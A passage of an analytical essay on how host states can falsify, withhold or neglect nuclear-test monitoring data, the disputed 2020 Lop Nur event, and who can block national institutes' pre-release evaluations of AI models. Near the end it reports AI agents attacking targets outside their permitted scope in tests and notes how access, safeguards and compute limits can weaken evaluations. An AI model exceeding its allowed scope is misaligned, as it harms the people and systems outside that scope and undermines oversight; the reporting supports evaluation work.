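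Even a perfectly protected key does not fully prevent falsification, because the device signs whatever the station's equipment gives it, and the host physically controls that equipment. The signatures protect the data very well against an outsider or a dishonest relay, but much less well against the people who run the station. Part of this difficulty may date from the design stage. *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats and proposed security attributes* (1996), another Sandia report, points out that nobody had clearly stated which threats the network was supposed to resist.

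### Comparing one station with the rest

Sandia treats signatures and locks as one half of authentication and comparison with other stations as the other. Analysts can watch a station's background for sudden changes and check its signals against the rest of the network's. A recording of quiet ground would soon fail this test because it would not contain the next large earthquake abroad, and earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more occur several times a day on average. The IDC's software also looks for strings of zeros and repeated values, which would catch the crudest fake data.

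A more capable forger would leave the real recording running and remove only the explosion. At an array, the forger would have to change every sensor's data consistently. A wave that crosses the array at 8 kilometres per second reaches two sensors 2 kilometres apart with a delay of a quarter of a second, or ten readings. The forger would have to get these delays right for all nine sensors within a few minutes, before the data are signed. A government might manage this for a test it had planned for months, but is unlikely to manage it for an accident.

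Other countries' stations would still record a large explosion. Heinonen's *Seismology improves situational awareness* notes that the Finnish station FINES clearly recorded North Korea's tests from thousands of kilometres away, and calls this kind of monitoring "nearly impossible to spoof or jam". That is fair for large explosions, but a very small one might give a usable signal only at one or two nearby stations, which could belong to the country that set it off.

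Seismic stations outside the IMS can help fill this gap, but their data may be less secure. In tests, Michael Samios and colleagues found that many ordinary instruments send unencrypted data and have weak login controls (Seismological Society of America, *Tests Reveal Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Common Seismological Equipment*, 2021).

### Air samples and laboratories abroad

Comparing stations is less useful for radionuclide data, because a plume may pass only one station. But each station also produces physical evidence, a filter through which it pumps at least 12,000 cubic metres of air a day. The Secretariat can have the filter measured again at one of the network's laboratories. Most of the 89 hosts have no such laboratory, so their samples have to go abroad. If a host had edited the measurement before signing it, or adjusted the detector to miss something, the laboratory would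 get a different result.

The laboratory cannot tell where the air that passed through a filter came from. At manual stations such as those in Beijing and Guangzhou, an operator changes the filter by hand every day and could swap a contaminated filter for one exposed elsewhere. The station's reports on air flow and filter position make this harder, but the host also controls the instruments that produce them. An older filter might be detectable because its short-lived natural radioactivity would have decayed further than expected.

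A bigger weakness is that the laboratories are mainly useful for checking suspicious samples. According to Coyne and colleagues, their tasks include confirming that a sample contains the products of a nuclear explosion and clarifying irregular results. The Secretariat would have little reason to send a sample to a laboratory if the host had falsified it to look ordinary. If the Secretariat did ask for the sample, the host would still have to hand it over.

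### Why silence is easier

Coyne and colleagues, Sandia, and Crawford and Chadwick report no case in which anyone suspected a host of falsifying IMS data. The suspicions about Russia in 2019 concerned missing data. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that falsification has never happened, because governments are unlikely to make such accusations in technical papers and a successful forgery would go undetected.

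There are better reasons to think forgery is rare. It takes equipment, preparation and several people who keep quiet. It also leaves a permanent record, because the treaty requires the CTBTO to store all raw data, and analysts with better methods could discover the forgery years later. The host would then have no innocent explanation, and other governments would doubt all the data its stations had sent.

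A host can stop the data just by disconnecting a cable, and it can reconnect the cable the next day. It can blame the gap on a fault, which is believable because ordinary outages are common. Forgery's one advantage is that it leaves no gap, which would matter to a government whose outage would attract attention at the wrong moment. But it would be easier for such a government to neglect its stations until outages are so common that one more attracts little attention.

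## What a missing station costs and what bargaining power it gives

A government that neglects its stations or switches them off gains bargaining power only if someone needs the missing data. Its leverage is the data the CTBTO loses when the host withdraws, minus what other sources can replace, such as IMS stations in other countries, seismic networks outside the IMS, satellites and intelligence.

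Some governments can replace a lost station's data more easily than others. The CTBTO's sensors are often less capable than national ones, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026). The United States might therefore hardly notice the loss of a station that a small member state could not do without. It also keeps improving its own detection methods. *US says it conducted experiment* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions. The blast imitated the kind of muffled nuclear test that Washington accuses China of conducting, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

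A threat to withdraw also has to be credible, which depends on what the host would lose by carrying it out.

### Why signals that cross borders limit leverage

Stations on several continents can record a large underground explosion, so a state cannot hide one by closing its own stations or withholding their recordings. China's test of 5 October 1993 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western region of Xinjiang, had a magnitude of at least 5.65. *The Lop Nor nuclear explosion of 5 October 1993* (Fyen and Ringdal, 1993) describes how NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, had monitored the site as an experiment for several days beforehand. *Nuclear Explosions Records from Lop Nor Test Site* (2020) reports that sensitive stations in Central Asia also operated throughout the years of Chinese testing.

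A host state's leverage grows as explosions get smaller, because fewer stations record them and analysts usually need several recordings to locate one. For an event on the surface, analysts must find the latitude, longitude and time. Each station's arrival time gives them one equation, so they need at least three stations, or four if the depth is also unknown. A single array can give a rough location by itself, because the delays between its sensors show the wave's direction and the time between the arrivals of the faster and slower waves gives the distance. But small errors in direction become large errors in position several hundred kilometres away.

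In some places, the network has few stations to spare. Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that when all 50 primary seismic stations are running, every point on the continents should have at least three of them within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres. Where there are only three, losing one leaves too few nearby stations to locate a small event by arrival times alone.

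Some stations are also worth more than others. According to Kitov, combining an array's sensors improves its sensitivity by up to the square root of their number. In theory, a nine-sensor array, such as either of China's, can detect a signal a third as strong as a single sensor needs, which lowers the smallest detectable magnitude by about 0.5. The real gain is smaller, but the network still loses much more when a host withdraws an array than when it withdraws a single sensor.

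### An invented example

Suppose five stations would record a small explosion with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes the stations succeed or fail independently. Analysts need at least three recordings.

| Stations in operation | Chance of at least three recordings |
|---|---|
| All five | 66 per cent |
| All but the weakest | 56 per cent |
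| All but the best | 29 per cent |
| All but the best two | 6 per cent |
| All but the best, plus an outside station with a probability of 0.6 | 54 per cent |

Without the best station, the network can still detect the explosion in two ways. The 0.8 station and at least two of the three weaker ones may record it, with probability 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. Or the 0.8 station may miss it while all three weaker ones record it, with probability 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012. The total probability of detection is about 29 per cent.

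The host of the best station can thus cut the chance of detection by 37 percentage points, although it controls only one station in five. If the CTBTO could replace that station with an outside one that had a 0.6 probability of recording the event, the loss, and with it the host's leverage, would fall to 12 points. A host that owned the best two stations would have far more leverage, because without them all three weak stations would have to record the event for it to be detected.

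The size of the explosion matters just as much. If it were large enough for each of the five stations to have a 99 per cent chance of recording it, the network could lose any two and still detect it 97 per cent of the time. Repeated testing also weakens a host's position. Without the best station, the network would still have a 97 per cent chance of detecting at least one of ten such small tests, but without the best two, the chance would fall to 46 per cent.

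### Real events that only one or two stations recorded

Two events in western China on 22 June 2020 show how quickly redundancy disappears as events get smaller. An event of magnitude 3.87 occurred in northern Xinjiang at 10:38 UTC, and IDC analysts matched 19 wave arrivals to it, Kitov reports. The disputed event near Lop Nur, at 09:18, had a magnitude of 2.75, so its signal was roughly 13 times weaker. NORSAR had a usable recording of it from only one station.

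Kitov also estimates, from more than 5,000 events since 2003, that the IDC's reviewed bulletin for the wider region is complete only above a magnitude of about 4.0. Below that, the bulletin still includes many events, but it misses a larger share as magnitude falls, so nobody can count on it to include a particular one.

North Korea's test site is another example. The IDC gave even the country's first test, in 2006, a magnitude of about 4.1, which is large enough for distant stations to detect. But almost all the small aftershocks at the site have magnitudes below 3, and only two IMS stations, USRK in Russia and KSRS in South Korea, can detect them, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). If Russia cut off USRK, the network would still detect another North Korean test as large as the earlier ones, but only KSRS could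 detect events as weak as the aftershocks.

Better analysis can partly make up for a missing station. Kitov used a method that compares new recordings with the stored signals of earlier events nearby. Because it matches the shape of a known signal, it can find signals too weak for the IDC's usual software, which detects a sudden rise in energy. He writes that the method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold, and that in trials analysts confirmed 50 to 70 per cent more events than the IDC's bulletin contained.

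Old recordings are especially useful at known test sites. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites two experts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who think the IMS may be able to detect explosions there down to a few tons. The method works less well at a new site, because the stored event generally has to be within a few kilometres of the new one if the station is fairly close. A working station must also have recorded the new event.

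### The noble gas from North Korea's 2013 test

Radioactive gas crosses borders too, but far less reliably than seismic waves. North Korea hosts no IMS station, so any radioactive evidence of its tests has to come from abroad. According to CTBTO, the IMS noble gas network was the only system to detect radioactivity from North Korea's third announced test, in February 2013. The main detection was at Takasaki, Japan, in April, almost eight weeks after the explosion.

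North Korea gained little by keeping the network off its territory, since seismic stations recorded the test at once and the Takasaki station in neighbouring Japan later measured the gas. But the case also shows how much leverage a willing host can have. If Japan had switched Takasaki off that week, no national system would have supplied an equally good measurement. Seismic data would still have shown an explosion, but governments would have had weaker evidence that it was nuclear.

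However, a neighbour's station is not a dependable substitute. If the wind had blown differently, the same North Korean policy could have left the CTBTO with no radioactive evidence.

### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China was also preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

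DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. The CTBTO replied the same day that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. Rodgers and Bermudez quote the statement in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

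Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the explosion had occurred at 09:18 UTC and had a magnitude of 2.75. The recording came from PS23, an IMS seismic station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying that the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake" and did not fit a mining blast either. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel 2026) reports that he would not say how large the test had been or whether the United States had other intelligence.

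The CTBTO responded the same day, reporting two very small events at that time, twelve seconds apart and far below its detection threshold. It could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone. The two positions it gave are about 59 kilometres apart, probably more because the estimates are uncertain than because the events were that far apart.

Osugi (2026) writes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that both positions are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Rombach still places the event beneath the site. NORSAR's view that nobody can fix the position precisely is more convincing, because NORSAR had only one good recording.

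China denied the accusation both times. On 11 February, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, which President Trump had ordered the previous October. After Yeaw's speech, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "entirely unfounded", according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*.

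#### What independent analysts found

NORSAR confirmed a small signal from the region but could not tell whether it came from a nuclear test. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which is typical of explosions because they push outwards in all directions. An earthquake moves rock along a fault and produces mostly shear waves, but it radiates them unevenly, so a single station may lie in a direction where they are weak. Good recordings from several directions would probably show whether this had happened at Makanchi.

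The twelve-second gap is also ambiguous. Rombach interprets it as an explosion and then the collapse of its cavity, and argues that it fits neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that two small earthquakes can look the same. In the same article, Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, says a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the signal.

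Other public evidence adds little. Michigan Public (2026) reported, before Yeaw had given the time, that Jeffrey Lewis had found no sign of an explosive test near the site in public seismic data. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but they note that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in the tunnel without leaving visible signs. They also found an American record of a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away at 6:38 p.m. local time. This is almost certainly Kitov's 10:38 event, which came 80 minutes too late to be the alleged test.

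Kitov reprocessed three days of IMS data and found 30 small events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. He does not link any of them to the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, mostly in places with a history of activity, so he suspects mining and other industry. The disputed event also occurred within those hours, in the local afternoon, so an ordinary industrial blast is a serious possibility. It would be less likely if there was no mine or construction site nearby.

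#### How large a test could have been

According to Rombach, the US State Department estimates that the event looked like an explosion of 10 tons. NORSAR estimates 3 to 15 tonnes, though Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the magnitude might correspond to tens of tons. If China used decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a cavity to muffle it, the real yield depends on how well the cavity worked.

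| Setting | Reduction in apparent yield | Real yield if it looked like 10 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel-like cavity (chemical explosions) | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tons |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tons |
| Salt dome, the best result on record | 70 times | 700 tons |

The first row uses Kitov's figures, and the other two come from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that Liang cites. Sources disagree about the type of rock at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang says China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock. Kitov notes that hard rock has another drawback for anyone hiding a test, because radioactive material may leak through its cracks.

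Rombach uses the middle row to argue that a nuclear explosion probably took place, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful than 200 to 400 tons. This argument is circular, because the yield is that high only if China muffled, or "decoupled", the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the claim that it was hiding a nuclear test. Without decoupling, the same recording fits about 10 tons of chemical explosives.

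The public evidence justifies suspicion but not Yeaw's confidence. The wave pattern fits an explosion, China had reasons to test, and satellite images from other years show new tunnels and shafts at Lop Nur. But one weak recording and an uncertain location cannot show that the source was nuclear, and nobody has announced finding radioactive traces. The United States may have better evidence that it has kept secret.

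### Whether Chinese stations would have helped

By June 2020 China had five certified stations: two seismic arrays, at Lanzhou and Hailar, and three radionuclide stations. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, says that the United States complained in its 2020 compliance report that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. In April 2020 a CTBTO spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that transmissions from the five stations had been interrupted in 2018 but had been continuous since the end of August 2019.

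All five were therefore probably sending data in June 2020. Her statement can't prove this because she made it two months earlier, and neither the CTBTO's statements of February 2026 nor NORSAR's analysis mentions a Chinese recording. Member states could check this in the archive in Vienna.

Even if the Lanzhou and Hailar arrays were both working, they may have recorded nothing useful. Lanzhou is roughly 1,350 kilometres from the positions the CTBTO published and Hailar about 2,500, while Makanchi is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. China's four uncertified auxiliary seismic stations would have helped even less, since all are farther away than Lanzhou. China's slow certification was therefore probably not decisive.

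A later magnitude 4.8 earthquake gives some idea of which stations record Lop Nur well. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found its clearest signals in Central Asia and Alaska, and weaker ones in China, Europe and Australia. They attribute the difference to the direction in which the earthquake sent most of its energy. An explosion radiates energy more evenly, so Chinese stations might record one more clearly. Still, the finding shows that a station in the same country is not always the best placed.

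The recordings that could settle the dispute probably come from stations outside the IMS. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large national network, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely" have relevant data. With a few recordings from closer stations, analysts could locate the event and see whether its waves were equally strong in all directions. The Chinese network is largely closed to outsiders, and the treaty would not require China to open it, because a host's duties concern its IMS stations.

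The radionuclide stations could have provided a different kind of evidence, but a well-contained small test might have released nothing for them to collect. If they were working and measured nothing unusual, that would be only weak evidence against a test.

China's most valuable leverage in this case was thus its national data, which it had never promised to share. Within the IMS, Kazakhstan was the most important host. If its station PS23 had been out of service on 22 June 2020, NORSAR would not have had its one good recording, and the CTBTO might have had nothing to report. A government that wanted a blind spot at its test site might gain more by persuading a neighbour to neglect a station than by closing its own. There is no evidence that China tried this.

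### What hosts gain by cooperating

The June 2020 dispute shows one good reason for a host to want working stations. If a government is falsely accused and a nearby station was already sending signed data, other states can check the accusation against recordings the government could not easily have altered afterwards. China could still publish data from its national network, but critics could reasonably ask whether anyone had edited them in the six years since.

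This benefit is greatest for a government that has nothing to hide, so China's silence is some evidence of guilt, though fairly weak evidence. Rombach thinks China's failure to offer convincing counterarguments makes the American claim more credible. But a government that treats everything near its nuclear sites as secret might refuse to release data whether or not it had tested, and if it released data to answer one accusation, it would face the same demand at the next.

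Access to other states' data is also valuable, but it gives states little reason to host a station, because signatories receive the data whether or not they host one. A host that stopped transmitting today would keep its access, since nobody can yet suspend its rights. Access does give states a reason to stay in the CTBTO, and a member that wants the organization to work may hesitate to stop transmitting in case others do the same.

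Hosts benefit more directly from civil uses. The CTBTO mentions earthquake monitoring, tsunami warnings, climate research and predicting monsoon rains. When Chinese data began to arrive in 2014, Randy Bell, then director of the IDC, said the flow should also help China with disaster mitigation and research. The CTBTO also pays most of the cost of a well-equipped station that the host's own scientists can use. But they could often keep using it if the government cut the link to Vienna, so this benefit is a better reason to accept a station than to keep transmitting from it.

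The treaty also offers hosts political influence, since the number of facilities a state hosts helps decide who fills at least a third of each region's seats on the Executive Council. Article II, paragraph 29, in the text published by CTBTO, also counts nuclear capabilities, expertise in monitoring and contributions to the budget, and each region decides how to rank all the criteria. China's region has eight of the 51 seats, so it would fill at least three this way.

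China would surely get one of those seats anyway because of its nuclear arsenal and its budget contribution. The rule is more useful to a state such as Indonesia, which has no nuclear weapons but hosts several seismic stations. But it counts facilities even if they send no data, which is an obvious weakness. There is also no Council until the treaty enters into force.

A large host would keep most of its present benefits if its stations briefly stopped sending data, which helps explain why Russia could let this happen in 2019. A permanent withdrawal would do the host more harm, because it would remove the government's best defence against false accusations and give other hosts an excuse to withdraw. This leverage is more useful for resisting a particular demand than for extracting regular concessions.

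### Whether dependence makes the Secretariat cautious

The Secretariat needs China's stations and goodwill, so it has a motive to avoid offending Beijing. Floyd had visited China to present a station's certificate four months before the American accusation. Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd first said that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a test and then, eleven days later, reported two events of unknown cause.

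The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the first did not say that nothing had happened, although it gave that impression. If the CTBTO could not tell what had caused the two events, it also could not rule out a very small test, and a franker first statement would have said so.

A fairly good innocent explanation is that CTBTO staff did not know what time to check. DiNanno named a day but no time, and Kitov had to process three days of data because he did not know which time zone the claim referred to. He found only one event for the region in the IDC's reviewed bulletin for 22 June, the larger one at 10:38, so staff who looked there would have missed the two small events at 09:18. The second statement begins by referring to 09:18, which Yeaw had just made public. The CTBTO's claim to have done "more detailed analyses" before the first statement fits this explanation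 less well, unless staff were looking only for larger explosions.

The Secretariat made the American claim harder to dismiss when it published coordinates and confirmed that there had been a signal at the time Yeaw gave. If it had wanted to protect China, it could have repeated its first statement. Osugi suspects that the Secretariat may have been in contact with Washington, since its new statement came on the same day as Yeaw's speech. The Secretariat also depends on the United States, whose contribution for 2026 was still outstanding in the middle of the year, according to Rombach. Pressure from two sides could make an organization cautious without making it favour either.

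The Secretariat's mandate offers a simpler explanation for its caution, because only states may judge what an event was. The Secretariat has been careful even about North Korea, which hosts no station and so has no such leverage. In 2014 it referred to the country's "announced" nuclear tests, attributing the claim to the North Korean government. The comparison is limited because North Korea declared its tests, so the Secretariat had no need to accuse it. Still, if the Secretariat were cautious mainly because it feared losing stations, it would probably use blunter language about a state that has none.

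The Russian case in 2019 is better evidence that dependence on the host state matters. The Secretariat had strong reasons to be suspicious, yet it publicly thanked the Russian operators. It needed them to restore the stations, and accusing Russia publicly might have delayed that. But Zerbo also published the map of the plume, despite the risk of angering Moscow.

Dependence on host states has probably made the Secretariat more polite to them, at least when it wants them to repair something. There is no good evidence that this dependence has made the Secretariat suppress a finding. Weak data and a narrow mandate are enough to explain nearly everything the Secretariat said in 2026, except the misleading confidence of its first statement.

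## What a government controls when its institute tests AI models

The CTBTO depends on its host states because the treaty left them in control of the monitoring stations. No international AI agency exists yet, so its designers could still choose differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology such an agency might use, describes the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. Some of these proposals would start from national institutes, the government bodies that run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves.

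### Proposals for an agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out five phases leading to an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National institutes begin by testing the GPT-5 generation of models. They then build structures for sharing data and testing together, while governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards and harmonize their rules. The agency starts checking compliance only in the fourth phase, when it compares what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings. In the last phase, it pilots inspections of data centres to check whether anyone has tampered with monitoring features in the chips.

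For most of this path, the agency would know little more than the institutes told it. None of the five phases provides for a state that withdraws its institute. Such a state might face pressure from another part of Belfield's plan, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty lets suppliers sell nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards, so an AI version would presumably make chip deliveries depend on cooperation. This condition would hurt countries that import advanced chips but would hardly affect the United States, whose companies design most of them.

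*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would give national institutes more authority. Developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits. An international network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would also let states verify one another's compliance. But the network could pause development only after finding unacceptable risks, and a government that feared such a finding could keep its institute from testing the model.

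*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a more specific response to a state that stops cooperating. Its International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, based on how well they oversee AI. Other states would ban imports of goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell it chips. The organization would not need forced access to laboratories, but it would need large economies to enforce the ban against one another.

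An agency could also have its own means of checking. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a multilateral body that would rely on chips that certify compliance by themselves, and would send auditors when someone disputed the result. The proposal still needs to specify what the chips would attest, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response to a violation would escalate. The paper also concedes that international agreements are hard to enforce when governments are in conflict.

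The necessary hardware isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the proposals it surveys depend on tools such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, none of which yet works well enough for regulators. An agency founded in the next few years would therefore need people to test models, and many of those who do this for governments work at national institutes.

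### The institutes and their network

The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023. It is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no legal power to compel access, and only legislation could change this, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect.

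Its American counterpart was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the Department of Commerce and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

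The American centre also depends on consent. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release. Developers can choose whether to supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives. So a change of government policy can alter the terms of testing even if no developer asks for it.

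On 3 August the White House said it had finalized a separate voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A foreign government therefore cannot tell what an American test under this framework covers, or whether a model that passed it would also pass that government's own tests.

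The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a legal power that the British and American institutes lack. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act applies to developers that put their models on the European market, so a company can avoid it by keeping its models off that market. A company could also face contradictory orders if its home government forbade it to share a model that the Commission had asked to see.

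China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. Providers must also explain their training data and give technical help when the authorities inspect them. The rules focus more on chatbot output that reaches the public than on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, though an inspector could presumably ask about both. In 2025, Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the institutes abroad.

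Britain coordinates the network that links those institutes, and China is not a member. In December 2025, UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* listed the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network had just changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

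The network has no authority over its members. In its *Mission statement*, members plan to share their most relevant research results "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each of them. There is also debate about what they should share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) weighs the opportunities against the risks and offers only a tentative proposal.

For their first joint exercise, in November 2024, the network's members chose to test Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose parameters Meta had already published. Anyone could download it, so no developer or government could block the test. Outside the network's joint programme, the British and American institutes together tested a closed model, OpenAI's o1, before its release in 2024. That test required the consent of OpenAI and both governments.

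### Who can stop an evaluation

If a national institute wants to test a foreign company's new model before its release, three parties can interfere: the developer, the government that runs the institute, and the developer's home government. When the American centre tests an American model, the two governments are the same.

| Step | Developer | Institute's government | Developer's home government |
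|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Can refuse | Can forbid the test | Can ask or order the developer to refuse |
| Version with safeguards off | Can refuse | Can forbid its use | Can ask or order the developer to refuse |
| Computing power | Can limit it if the model runs on its servers | Controls the budget | Can act through the developer |
| Test material | Little control | Controls it | Can withhold secret material of its own |
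| Staff | Can hire them away | Controls posts and pay | Little control |
| Analysis | Can withhold records of the test | Can direct or stop it | Little control |
| Release of results | Can make access depend on confidentiality | Can forbid it | Can apply diplomatic pressure |

The institute's own government can stop the evaluation at any step. The developer and its home government have most of their power at the beginning, because they cannot easily take back the results once a foreign institute has run its tests.

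### Access to the model

A developer can usually keep a model on its own servers and let the institute send requests to it, rather than hand over a copy. This protects the parameters, which are very valuable to competitors, but also lets the developer end the test at any time.

The British institute's two best-known tests of 2026 depended on the developers' consent. Anthropic gave it access to the first Mythos model at the launch in April, and OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before the public release in September. But the institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and similar American organizations had access.

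Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to the model (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic has not explained the decision, so it may have been the company's own. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Washington had already used its legal powers in June to temporarily bar foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, another Anthropic model. After that, Anthropic might well have held back a model without any new instruction.

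Later in September the American government intervened more directly. Politico reported on the 24th that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official told Politico that these were American companies and that Washington followed this policy for every new frontier model.

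This could be consistent with the British test of Astra a few weeks earlier, because American agencies may have reviewed that model first. If so, the policy allowed British testing, but its timing depended on the American government. The stated aim is to check that models are secure before sharing them with partners, which is reasonable for a government worried about cyberattacks. That justification would be more convincing if the review had a published deadline.

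Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. They seem to have counted from Politico's report to one in the Telegraph on 11 October, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 21 days after Mythos 5.1, so an institute that waited 17 days for one model could have little time left before the next.

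It's less clear how much testing the institute lost. The request is well documented, but neither company has said publicly whether it complied, and British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example doesn't show that those two companies had resumed access. Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

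### Safeguards, computing power and test material

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that block harmful questions or answers. If an institute tests a model with these protections on, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the protections worked. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the protections. Only the developer can provide a closed model without them, so it can allow a test but make it much less informative by offering only the public version.

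The British test of Astra took place entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence of how often the released product would behave this way, but a test of the released product might have missed the tendency.

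The institute used a similar arrangement in a July test, when it disabled the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and gave the agents live internet access, according to OpenAI. The agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks, but the institute identified 19 events in which they went beyond this limit. Two involved the OpenAI model and the rest involved another company's models. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute has since tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. An incident like this gives a developer or government a good reason to suspend testing, but either could also use it as a pretext, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

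Computing power affects a result less visibly than access does. The institute runs difficult tests many times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. One test simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

If the model's true success rate is 20 per cent and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails every time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, in ten attempts and 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, in three. An institute that could make only three attempts would therefore report, about half the time, that the model had never managed the task. The institute's government could reduce the number of attempts by cutting the budget, or the developer could do so by limiting the institute's use of the developer's servers,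 and either could still truthfully say that the evaluation had taken place.

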